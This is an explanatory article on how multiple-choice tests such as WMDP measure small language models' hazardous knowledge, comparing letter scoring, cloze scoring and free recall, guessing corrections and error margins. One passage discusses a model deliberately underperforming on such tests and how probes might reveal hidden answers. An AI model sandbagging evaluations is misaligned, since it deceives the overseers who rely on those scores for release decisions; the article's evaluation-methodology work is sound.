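# Recognition versus free recall in measuring small models' hazardous knowledge

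## Recognition, recall and the tests of hazardous knowledge

Tests of hazardous knowledge estimate how much a language model knows that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer system. Developers run these tests before they release a model. Most of the tests are multiple-choice, so they measure recognition, the ability to pick the correct answer from a list. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would not know the answer and so could not provide such a list. The model would have to produce the answer from the question alone, which is called free recall.

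A recognition score may overstate or understate what a model can recall. Both errors are plausible for small models, meaning language models with roughly ten billion parameters or fewer. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. Models small enough to run on a phone have about one to four billion parameters.

### One fact, three ways of asking

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A tester can use those probabilities in different ways to check whether the model knows a harmless fact, such as that the main ore of aluminium is bauxite.

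| Method | What the model receives | What counts as its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | "What is the main ore of aluminium?", the options A hematite, B bauxite, C galena, D cinnabar, and the cue "Answer:" | Whichever of the four letters is most probable as the next token |
| Cloze scoring | The question and the cue, with no options | Whichever of the four ore names is most probable as a continuation |
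| Free recall | The question and the cue, with no options | Whatever text the model writes |

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model whose weights anyone can download, gives the rule for letter scoring. If $x$ is everything the model receives, the chosen letter is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \log p(\ell \mid x).$$

A program reads the model's probabilities for the four answer tokens and picks the highest, without having the model generate any text. It does this even if some other token is more probable than all four. Cloze scoring works the same way, except that the program compares whole answers by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each one. Longer answers tend to get lower totals just because they are longer, so testers often divide the total by the answer's length.

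In free recall, the model is no longer restricted to four candidates. Under greedy decoding, the simplest way of generating text, at each step the model outputs the most probable token in its entire vocabulary (about 152,000 tokens in Beam's case).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model sees only the question and assigns 4% probability to "bauxite", 1% to "hematite", less to the other two listed ores, and 20% to "alumina", which is the refined oxide and not an ore. Cloze scoring marks the model right because "bauxite" is more probable than the other three options. In free recall, greedy decoding from the same probabilities yields "alumina", which is wrong. Cloze scoring falls between recognition and free recall because the model never sees the options, but the right answer only has to be more probable than three preselected alternatives. Blind guessing scores 25% under either scoring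 method and close to zero in free recall.

### What psychologists mean by the distinction

The terms "recognition" and "recall" come from the study of human memory. A person who recalls something has to come up with a possible answer and then judge whether it is right. In recognition, they only have to judge an answer they are given, which is why people usually recognise more than they can recall.

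In the tip-of-the-tongue state, a person cannot produce a word but may still know its first letter or rough length, and recognises it at once on seeing it. Feeling-of-knowing is the sense, after failing to recall an answer, that one would recognise it, and these predictions are correct more often than chance would allow. So a person who fails to produce an answer may still have it stored. Recognition is usually easier than recall, but people sometimes recall a word that they failed to recognise in a list, when the cue for recall is closer to the setting in which they learned it.

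The same gap appears in classroom tests. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020), an account of writing multiple-choice tests for students, notes that thinking of a vulnerability is often much harder than recognising one in a list, and that including a clever attack as an option can spoil the question.

For language models, "recognition" and "recall" are names for two tasks and do not imply that a model searches its memory or has a feeling of familiarity. The same kind of computation, next-token prediction, produces the letter in one task and the written answer in the other. As with people, a model can pass one task and fail the other on the same fact. However, recognition need not be the easier task for a small model, because matching "bauxite" to the letter B, which is trivial for a literate adult, can itself be difficult for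 the model.

### WMDP and why its questions are proxies

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the public test that several developers now use to measure hazardous knowledge. The test also serves as a benchmark for unlearning methods, which try to remove chosen knowledge from a model after training. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, convened the project with the data company Scale AI. The center's announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners.

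Academics and technical consultants drew up threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to get through, and then wrote questions that such an attacker might run into. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop. Its first release held 4,157 questions, and the current version holds 3,668, according to Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the test's page in a public collection of ready-made evaluations. The current version has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity, each with four options.

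A public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would help attackers, so Li and colleagues instead collected items about knowledge that the dangerous knowledge builds on, that resembles it, or that forms one part of it. Experts flagged items that seemed too sensitive, and the team removed them.

The team used those removed items to check the proxy. It kept 122 sensitive biology questions private and gave them to two models, Zephyr-7B (7 billion parameters) and Yi-34B (34 billion). Each model's accuracy on the private set was similar to its accuracy on the public one, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that accuracy on the public items tracks accuracy on more dangerous ones, at least for these two models. The check didn't measure recall, because the team also scored the private questions as multiple choice.

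The contrast between recognising and recalling a fact fits the cybersecurity part less well than the biology and chemistry parts. In the first release, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions fell into categories for reviewing assembly code, reviewing functions and dissecting network packets. Questions like these test whether a model can interpret material it is given.

### Why multiple choice

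Li and colleagues give practical reasons for using multiple choice. They wanted an automatic measure that other researchers could easily use and build on, and multiple choice was already a common way to test what language models know. Grading takes almost no effort, because a program only has to compare two letters. Free-response answers need a human expert or a second model to grade them, and either can make mistakes.

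Letter scoring also works on base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as chat assistants, because it requires only the probability of the next token. It avoids refusals too, since the model doesn't write a reply. In a free-recall test, a model that declines to answer a question about a pathogen may know the answer, but its refusal would look like ignorance unless testers counted it separately.

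Even when models write out their choice, refusals seem to be rare. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the WMDP biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, while three other models refused none. Refusals were much more common when Reflection AI gave Beam 398 open requests about high-risk biology that a model ought to decline. Beam declined about 65% of the time. A knowledge test built from such prompts would mostly measure safety training.

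Li and colleagues also say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They add that a high-scoring model is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon would require.

### How the scores enter a release decision

Meta published its report when it released the weights of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code. Meta argued for release by comparing the model with three capable open models that people could already download and asking whether the new model would add to the risk.

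| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 69.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% |

Meta considered these results alongside hacking challenges and tests of laboratory troubleshooting, and concluded that the model posed no frontier risk beyond what was already available. Comparing models gives some protection against a flawed test, because a format that raised every model's score by ten points would leave the ranking unchanged. But the ranking could be wrong if the format raises some models' scores more than others, which seems most likely when a small model is compared with a large one.

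Reflection AI relied on WMDP more heavily in chemistry. Beam, which has 501 billion total parameters, scored 62.4% on the chemistry questions, in a field of open models that scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. The company rated Beam's chemical-weapons risk "Limited", meaning the model does not materially change the balance between attackers and defenders relative to comparable open models. WMDP was the only chemistry benchmark in that part of the assessment, though the company also cited an outside evaluation and general barriers to misuse. It cautioned that a forced-choice score does not by itself demonstrate an operational ability to misuse chemistry.

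Amazon's reports use a more confident label. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, list WMDP as a measure of "hazardous-knowledge recall" and report about 0.82 in biology and 0.71 in chemistry. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) has the same wording, with scores of 0.84 and 0.66. Both models were choosing among four options, so what Amazon measured was recognition. The wording would be harmless if the two abilities always went together. (Amazon also ran open-ended tests and trials with human participants, and its decision did not hang on WMDP alone.)

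The benchmark has covered small models from the start, though neither Code World Model nor Beam is small. In the original paper, Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% in biology and 42.9% in cybersecurity, against a chance level of 25%, but these scores are harder to interpret than they appear.

### Two opposite worries

Multiple-choice options may inflate a model's score. They show the model a correct answer it might never have produced itself, and they may contain shortcuts, such as an unusually long correct option, that let it choose correctly without knowing the subject. If so, Zephyr's 65.5% in biology overstates what it could tell anyone. Li and colleagues already doubt whether a high-scoring model can put its knowledge to use, but the effect of the options raises the further concern that the model may not have the knowledge.

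The test format can also make a model score lower than its knowledge warrants. To do well under letter scoring, a model must link the content of an answer to its label, a skill called symbol binding, and small models may be bad at it. Other versions of the test require the model to write its choice in a prescribed form, and even large models sometimes get the form wrong. The template in Inspect Evals asks for the word "ANSWER" followed by a placeholder for the letter, and the placeholder begins with a dollar sign. On biology tests with a similar template, Reflection AI found that some models copied the dollar sign, so clear choices counted as missing until the company corrected for it. Meta found that Code World Model and Llama 4 Maverick occasionally produced malformed answers, and used another model to extract the intended choice.

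This second error is the greater safety risk because it undermines the inference that release decisions rely on most, that a low score means missing knowledge. The two errors do not necessarily cancel out. A score of 42.9% might reflect many lucky guesses and a few lost answers, or the reverse, and the total alone does not show which.

### Models that a developer cannot take back

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistake because every request passes through its systems. Krishna and colleagues report that Amazon strengthened its filters and increased its monitoring after an outside trial with nearly 800 participants found that Nova 2.0 Lite improved people's radiological attack planning.

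The developer of a model that runs on a phone, or whose weights are free to download, is not in that position. Users can keep the original file whatever the developer later publishes. They can run it offline, where no one filters the requests, and someone with modest skills can train the refusals out of it. Meta left this last possibility out of its assessment because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Developers can make a model unlearn hazardous material before release, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop people who hold the weights from teaching it back.

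An understated score could therefore lead a developer to release hazardous knowledge permanently. An overstated score can also do harm, because a developer may withhold a harmless model or strip useful science out of it. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, the model's accuracy on ordinary exam questions in virology and computer security fell sharply along with its WMDP score.

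## What a score near chance shows

A small model that scores 27% on a four-option test may know almost none of the answers. Whether a developer can conclude this from the score depends on what the model does when it doesn't know an answer and on how many questions the test has.

### Correcting for guessing

The usual assumption is that a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and picks blindly on the rest. A quarter of the blind picks will be right, so its expected accuracy $p$ is

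$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.25 + 0.75k.$$

Solving for $k$ gives the guess-corrected score,

$$k = \frac{p - 0.25}{0.75},$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect paper. Zephyr-7B's 65.5% in biology becomes 54%, and its 42.9% in cybersecurity becomes 24%. Under letter scoring a model doesn't literally guess, since the same question always gets the same letter. The formula only needs its choices on unknown questions to match the answer key a quarter of the time.

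Examiners have long used the same correction on tests for people. Frary's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (1988) gives it as $R - W/(C-1)$, where $R$ is the number of right answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $C$ the number of options per question. If the test-taker answers every question, dividing this by the number of questions gives the formula above. The correction then only rescales the scores, so it cannot change which of two models scores higher.

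Frary calls the name "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer, mainly because of partial knowledge. Someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions, but can rule out one wrong option on each, will average five right answers by guessing among the remaining three. The formula awards 1⅔ points for that result. Ruling out two wrong options on each question would raise the average corrected score to 33%, even though the person still couldn't have supplied any of the answers.

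The difference between knowing answers and ruling out wrong options matters most near chance. After Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, it scored 29.3% in biology, or about 6% after correcting for guessing. The model might know 6% of the answers, or it might know none and be able to rule out one wrong option on about half the questions, which would give the same score. Asked without options, it would produce some correct answers in the first case and hardly any in the second.

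A score corrected for guessing does not estimate free recall. In Frary's example of a spelling test, examinees who choose among printed spellings score higher than they would if they wrote dictated words, even after the correction, because they can recognise spellings that they can't produce. He adds that no theory predicts how much higher, so finding out takes an experiment.

The formula also assumes that no wrong option is especially attractive and that the model has no favourite letter. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* (Freeman, 1952) lists a preference for certain answer positions among the factors that weaken the mathematical model. Attractive wrong options lower the score. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (Frary, 1980) showed that a misinformed test-taker always has a lower expected score than a completely ignorant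 one.

### How much of a score is luck

Even if every assumption held, an ignorant model would rarely score exactly 25%. The standard error of an accuracy score $p$ on $N$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give the usual 95% margin. Near chance, the three parts of WMDP have these margins:

| WMDP subject | Questions | 95% margin at chance | Share of known answers needed to clear it |
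|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | ±2.4 points | 3.2% |
| Chemistry | 408 | ±4.2 points | 5.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | ±1.9 points | 2.5% |

A model that knows 5% of the answers and guesses the rest should score 28.75%. That score is outside the margin in biology but inside it in chemistry, where 5% is about 20 answers, so it would be evidence of knowledge only in biology. Because the model's actual score also varies with luck, it would clear the margin roughly six times in seven in biology and about two times in five in chemistry.

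Li and colleagues describe Zephyr's accuracy after unlearning as nearly random. That is fair for cybersecurity, where the model scored 24.9%. But its 29.3% in biology is 4.3 points above chance, which is too large a gap to put down to luck on a set of 1,273 questions. Some knowledge, or some ability to rule out options, seems to have survived.

Meta's report on Code World Model gives similar margins of ±2.3 points in biology and ±4.5 in chemistry. Meta computed them with a bootstrap, drawing 1,000 random sets of questions from the originals (allowing repeats) and taking the spread of the model's accuracy across those sets. The simple formula gives nearly the same margins at the model's scores, 2.3 and 4.6 points. The margin depends on the score and the number of questions, not on the size of the model.

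The intervals also limit what a comparison between models can show. In chemistry, Code World Model scored 1.3 points below Qwen3-Coder, whose margin of error was 4.6 points, so the difference could easily be luck. Their 5.1-point difference in biology is unlikely to be luck.

The simple formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), so it needs a reasonably large test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. The three WMDP subjects are large enough to avoid most of this error. But testers who split a subject into topics soon run short of questions, and with 50 on a topic, the margin at chance is already about 12 points.

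### The floor in free recall

On the chemistry questions an ignorant model gets about 102 of 408 right, give or take 17. Twenty known answers raise the expected total by only 15, because the model would have guessed five of them anyway. In free recall, where blind guessing contributes almost nothing, the same 20 answers would be obvious, provided the model could state them. (The floor isn't exactly zero, since a model can get a yes-or-no question right by luck.)

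If the model gets none of the 408 questions right, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester were certain that the model could never answer such a question. Bowyer and colleagues call this a clear failure of the method and recommend alternatives that still give sensible results when scores are at or near 0% or 100%.

The exact calculation is short. If the true rate of correct answers is $\pi$, the probability of 408 failures in a row is $(1-\pi)^{408}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

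$$\pi_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/408} \approx 0.7\%.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this bound for early drug trials in which no patient has had a given side effect. For the 1,273 biology questions, the bound would be about 0.24%. Multiple choice is far less precise, since even 5% knowledge tends to fall within the margin of error on the chemistry questions.

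Carter and Woolson warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm. The same caution applies here, and a model may also fail to give an answer it knows. The 0.7% is an upper bound on how often the model gives an acceptable answer to questions like these under this prompt. A model that refused all 408 questions would get the same bound regardless of what it knew. Correct answers in free recall are therefore good evidence that a model has the knowledge, but failures are weaker evidence that it doesn't.

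### Knowledge can grow while accuracy stays flat

Accuracy also depends on more than the probability a model assigns to the right answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from training compute. They tested five families of models, most of them below ten billion parameters, on twelve ordinary benchmarks.

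A multiple-choice score is produced in three steps. The model first assigns a probability to the correct answer out of everything it could output. The tester then divides this by the total probability of the listed options, and finally marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share. The last two steps also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the question is marked right. If a single wrong option has 0.6, it is marked wrong, although the correct option still has a probability of 0.4.

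On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer had a strong positive correlation with computation (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced that share to about 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

The ore question from earlier shows how learning can go unnoticed. Suppose a model first gives "bauxite" a probability of 0.1% and "hematite" 0.3%, and after further training gives them 4% and 6%. Cloze scoring marks the model wrong both times because "hematite" is still more likely. But a user who samples answers from the model would now get "bauxite" about once in 25 tries, up from once in 1,000.

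Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such effects don't cancel out over hundreds of questions. A shift of probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them rivals the correct answer, and nothing ensures an opposite shift on another question.

The result means a model can stay near 25% accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions through much of its training and still be learning the subject, though it may not have learned the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. Part of the rise in the correct answer's probability may come from the model learning, for example, that the answer is the name of an ore, without learning which one. Testers can at least see the rise if they record that probability alongside accuracy.

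### Telling the causes of a chance score apart

A score near 25% has at least four possible causes, and they call for different further tests.

| Cause | Further measurement | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | Free recall and cloze scoring on the same facts | Free recall stays near zero and cloze scoring near 25% |
| The format defeats the model | The same format, with harmless facts that the model states correctly unaided | It scores near 25% on these as well |
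| The wrong options mislead it | The same questions with the options reordered, then with new wrong options | It picks the same wrong answer in any position, and does better once that answer is gone |
| It underperforms deliberately | Different instructions, further training, or an examination of its internal activations | Accuracy rises sharply, or the activations reveal the right answers |

Misleading options can hide a model's knowledge behind a score near chance. For example, a model might know 10% of the answers on a four-option test, firmly prefer a wrong option on 30% of the questions and guess on the remaining 60%. It would get 10% right from knowledge and 15% from guessing, for a total of 25%, the same as chance. In general, on a four-option test, three confident errors cancel one known answer. A free-recall test could still detect the 10% the model knows.

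A model deliberately underperforms when it knows the answer but its training or instructions lead it to pick another. If it does this on every question it could answer and guesses on the others, its accuracy falls below chance, to $(1-k)/4$, where $k$ is the fraction of answers it knows. A score of 20% would then mean that it knows a fifth of the answers. Scores clearly below 25% are therefore a warning sign, though attractive wrong options can cause them too. A model that deliberately missed only some of the questions it could answer might score 25%, and its total would then look the same as guessing.

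Li and colleagues tested whether their unlearned models still contained hidden knowledge. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct option from a model's internal activations, on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance. This supports the view that unlearning did more than change the models' output, though linear probes would miss knowledge stored in a form too complicated for them to detect.

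Ignorance is the hardest of the four causes to confirm, because the evidence for it is that every other test found nothing. A developer who has run only the multiple-choice test doesn't have any of that evidence yet.

### Scoring 25% as the safest result

Some testers nevertheless rate a model as safer the closer its accuracy is to chance. *Harmful Knowledge*, an evaluation from the AI-testing software company LatticeFlow, uses four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its safety score is 1.0 at 25% accuracy and falls to 0 at both 0% and 100%.

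The values that LatticeFlow publishes match, to rounding, a line on each side of chance:

$$S = \begin{cases} 4p & \text{if } p \le 0.25 \\[4pt] 1 - \dfrac{p-0.25}{0.75} & \text{if } p > 0.25 \end{cases}$$

Above chance, the safety score is 1 minus the guess-corrected score. Below chance, it is the share of answers a model doesn't know, assuming it avoids every answer it does know. The design therefore has some logic, and it rightly doesn't reward a model for getting everything wrong. LatticeFlow also reports raw accuracy next to the safety score, so readers can see whether a model is above or below chance.

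But all four causes in the table above can produce a perfect 1.0. A small model that answers A to every question because it can't handle the format gets the safest possible score if the correct letters are evenly spread. So does the model that knows 10% of the answers and is misled on 30%. The verbal labels are also generous. LatticeFlow describes an accuracy of about 38% as "minimal hazardous knowledge retention", but correcting for guessing lowers that to 17%, or about 220 answers on a test the size of WMDP's biology set.

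Refusals can make the safety score misleading. LatticeFlow's worked examples give a single refusal a safety score of 1.0, but a refusal also counts as an incorrect answer, so a model that refused everything would have 0% accuracy and an overall score of 0. A model that knows nothing, refuses half the questions and guesses on the rest would get 12.5% right and a safety score of 0.5, which LatticeFlow labels as substantial hazardous knowledge. A model that knows 60% of the answers would have 70% accuracy if it answered everything. If it refused 64% of the questions at random, its accuracy would drop to 25% and its safety score would be perfect. The refusals would hide its knowledge, even though LatticeFlow says the evaluation is meant to detect knowledge that remains behind refusals.

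## How answer format can hide what a small model knows

Letter scoring requires a model to work out which option is right and then output the letter printed next to it. A model that can do the first but not the second scores about 25%, the same as a model that knows nothing.

In a language model the second task, symbol binding, is a separate step with its own place in the computation.

### From the options to a letter

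A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's activations, which are a list of numbers. Attention heads within each layer copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The final token's activations determine what the model outputs next.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) traces this process in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two instruction-tuned models, meaning they were further trained to follow requests. The researchers trained linear probes, the simple classifiers Li and colleagues used on their unlearned models, to predict each model's choice on school science questions. At the line break after the last option, before the prompt had asked for an answer, a probe could already predict which option the model would choose. Probes could predict the letter only later, at the tokens of the answer cue.

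The researchers shuffled the letters and left the texts in place to find out whether the early signal concerned the option's text or its letter. The probe at the line break still found the position of the winning text but could no longer predict the letter. The reverse was true near the end of the prompt. The models seem to select a text first and then attach a letter to it.

The evidence for the second stage is firmer. When Wong and colleagues overwrote the signal right after the options with one from a different version of the prompt, the output hardly changed. Overwriting the signal at the last token before the answer was enough to control which letter the model gave. So although information about the winning option is present early, the experiment doesn't show that the final letter depends on it in that form. The study also covers only two models and one prompt layout.

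Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, located the letter stage more precisely in Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They ran each question twice, for example with the right answer at A and then at B, and copied the final token's activations from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Olmo, copying layers before the 24th of 32 left the answer at A. Copying layer 24 switched it to B, and a single attention head accounted for the effect. Later layers raised the probability of the chosen letter. The other two models showed a similar pattern at different layers.

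Unfamiliar labels complicate the process. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen at first favoured A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only a few layers before the end.

### What fails in weaker models

Wiegreffe and colleagues also built a test that requires almost no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. Every finished model in the study could write the colour correctly when given no options, so if one fails the lettered version, the format must be the cause.

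The base version of Olmo 7B learned the format abruptly. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, its accuracy on the colour test rose from near chance to nearly 100%, while its scores on harder benchmarks were still poor. Before then, a letter-scored exam would have shown little about what the model had learned.

After the jump, the right letter usually scored highest, but only by a small margin that took much more training to widen. A slight preference for one letter can outweigh a margin that small.

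### Testing symbol binding by reordering the options

The term "symbol binding" comes from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022). They gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, and it chose A, pizza. When they swapped pizza and French beans, it chose A again, which now meant French beans.

Their test presents a question with its $n$ options in every possible order and counts how often the model picks each text. If $N_c$ is the number of orders in which it picks text $c$, the score is

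$$\text{PPA} = \frac{\max_c N_c}{n!},$$

where PPA stands for "proportion of plurality agreement". Four options can appear in 24 orders. A model that picks the same text every time scores 100%. A model that always answers A scores 25%, the lowest possible value, because each text sits at A in six of the 24 orders. (Picking at random would give about 35%, since one text always comes out ahead by luck.) The score measures consistency only, so a model that is consistently wrong also gets 100%.

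GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored close to 25% on 100 science questions. A version of GPT-2 trained on code and the smaller of two InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did too. The larger InstructGPT and Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, were far more consistent. GPT-3 did about half as well as those two but better than Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which has 178 billion parameters, so size evidently wasn't the only thing that mattered.

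These models are old, but the comparison still shows how much binding can affect a score. On the full set of 500 questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 41.4% by letter and 57.4% by the best version of cloze scoring. The larger InstructGPT, which started from GPT-3's weights, scored 77.4% by letter and 58.4% by cloze. Its cloze score was almost the same as GPT-3's, so most of the 36-point rise under letter scoring probably came from better use of the format rather than new facts.

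### Models with a favourite letter

A model that can't match letters to answer options still has to output a letter, and it often defaults to one it prefers. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured these preferences by removing the questions and replacing every option with the word "choice". All five models tested, none much larger than ten billion parameters, preferred the letter A wherever it stood in the list.

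In the most extreme case, GPT-2 answered A almost every time on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and scored 23.1%. A model that always answers A scores exactly the share of questions whose correct answer is A, whatever it knows. On MMLU, that share also averages 23.1% across the subjects. When Moore and colleagues rearranged the options so that A was never correct, GPT-2's score fell to 0.7%.

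A milder preference for certain answer positions can still distort the result. Mistral scored 39.3% on the ordinary test, 27.3% when A was never correct and 51.2% when D was never correct, although only the order of the options changed. Llama 3's scores varied less, staying between 56.0% and 62.9% across the four rearrangements.

One remedy, which Robinson and colleagues credit to the developers of the Atlas model, is to ask each question once for every rotation of the options and add up the probabilities each answer receives. Each answer then appears once under the letter the model favours. This should help a model whose probabilities for the letters differ only slightly, but it can't help one that chooses a letter regardless of the options.

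### How cloze scoring works and where it fails

Cloze scoring avoids letters altogether, so a model doesn't need symbol binding to do well. The tester instead has to decide how to compare answers of different lengths and wordings. If $q$ is the question and $a$ an answer, three common scores are

$$\ln P(a \mid q), \qquad \frac{\ln P(a \mid q)}{\text{length of } a}, \qquad \ln \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid \text{“Answer:”})}.$$

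One way to score an answer is by its raw log-probability. A second divides that by the number of tokens or characters in the answer. A third compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after only the word "Answer:", so an answer gets credit only if the question makes it more likely.

Suppose a correct answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and a wrong answer has one token with a probability of 0.04. The raw probability of the correct answer is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the wrong answer scores higher. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens is the same as taking the cube root of 0.025, which is about 0.29, so the correct answer now scores higher. But this correction can also unduly favor a long wrong answer if its later words are highly predictable from its first.

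GPT-3's cloze score on Robinson and colleagues' science questions was 35.0% with the raw score, 46.8% after correcting for length and 57.4% with the third method. A tester who reports a cloze score without naming the method omits a choice that changed GPT-3's result by 22 points.

Common wordings also have an unfair advantage. In an example from *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a model will usually give "bathtub" a higher probability than "whirlpool bath", even if "whirlpool bath" is the correct answer. The third score is meant to correct for this. Odd typography also lowers scores. When Robinson and colleagues randomly changed the capitalization of the options, Codex lost an average of 12.4 points under cloze scoring but only 1.3 under letter scoring.

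Some multiple-choice questions can't be answered without seeing the options together, such as those that include "none of the above" or ask for a comparison between answers. A cloze test never shows the options together, so these questions lower the score for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. The cloze version of WMDP's biology test therefore uses only a subset of the questions.

### Models that fail by letter and pass by cloze

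Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, in both letter and cloze formats on ten benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the eight weakest models scored near chance by letter but above chance by cloze. Their cloze scores included 31.4% for Pythia-1B, 38.6% for OLMo-1B, 44.6% for Pythia-6.7B and 46.4% for OLMo-7B. Corrected for guessing, OLMo-7B's cloze score is about 28%. Some of that may come from ruling out implausible answers, but almost none of it showed up in letter scoring.

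StableLM2-1.6B is an exception in the table of results. It is also one of the eight weakest models overall, but it did best when answering by letter, at 50.6%. Pythia-6.7B, a model four times its size, could not use that format.

Training seems to explain more than size does. A later version of OLMo-7B, with the same number of parameters, scored 66.9% by letter. Gu and colleagues tracked this version's MMLU scores during training. Its letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens of training, while its cloze score was already rising. After that, the letter score overtook the cloze score, which levelled off.

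For strong models, cloze scoring is the format that hides knowledge. Llama 3 70B got 93.7% on ARC-Challenge when scored by answer letter and 69.0% when scored by cloze. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend running both formats and keeping the higher score. This suits a test for hazardous knowledge, where missing an ability is worse than overstating one. It does push the score of a model without the knowledge slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, because the tester keeps the higher of two chance results.

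A model that can answer multiple-choice questions by letter in one setting may not be able to in another. In *Arabic Stable LM*, Alyafeai, Pieler and colleagues (2024) trained StableLM2-1.6B further, mostly on Arabic text. The model's cloze score on an Arabic counterpart of MMLU rose steadily during this training, but the model never learned to follow the letter format. It is unclear whether the extra training erased the skill or the skill had never extended to Arabic.

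The answer format also changed which small model scored higher. In the cloze format, the chat version of Arabic Stable LM scored 45.5%, while the two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 models scored about 31%. When the models answered by letter, one of those Qwen2 models came first among the small models and Arabic Stable LM came second. Meta's case for releasing Code World Model rested on comparisons between models. With models this small, the format could change the result of such a comparison.

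### When the letter and the written answer disagree

A chat model writing its own answer might begin with "The" or a refusal, then name an option other than the one with the most probable letter. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that the letter chosen from first-token probabilities often differs from the answer in the full reply.

Wiegreffe and colleagues' measurements suggest how a model's letter scores can differ from what it would write. When the prompt included three worked examples, Olmo 7B Instruct put nearly all its probability on the chosen letter. Without examples, the letter did not get such a large share, although accuracy was similar. In that case, letter scoring may be ranking four tokens that the model is unlikely to write.

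The letter may be wrong when the written answer is right, or the reverse, so either one can hide what the model knows. Testers can tell when the risk of disagreement is high by adding up the probabilities of the four letters. If the total is small, the letter score is a poor guide to what a user would read. Having the model write its choice avoids this problem but brings back the malformed answers that Meta and Reflection AI had to deal with.

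### Whether recent small models still lose points

The most recent broad comparison of the two formats is by Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*. They tested 22 models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Without worked examples, the average MMLU score was 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by cloze. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, it was 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by cloze. Nearly all the models showed the same preferences. The instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models with up to eight billion parameters scored as follows:

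| Model | MMLU, letter | MMLU, cloze | HellaSwag, letter | HellaSwag, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 45.8% | 35.1% | 25.2% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 58.6% | 38.4% | 34.5% | 70.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 60.3% | 44.1% | 53.5% | 81.2% |
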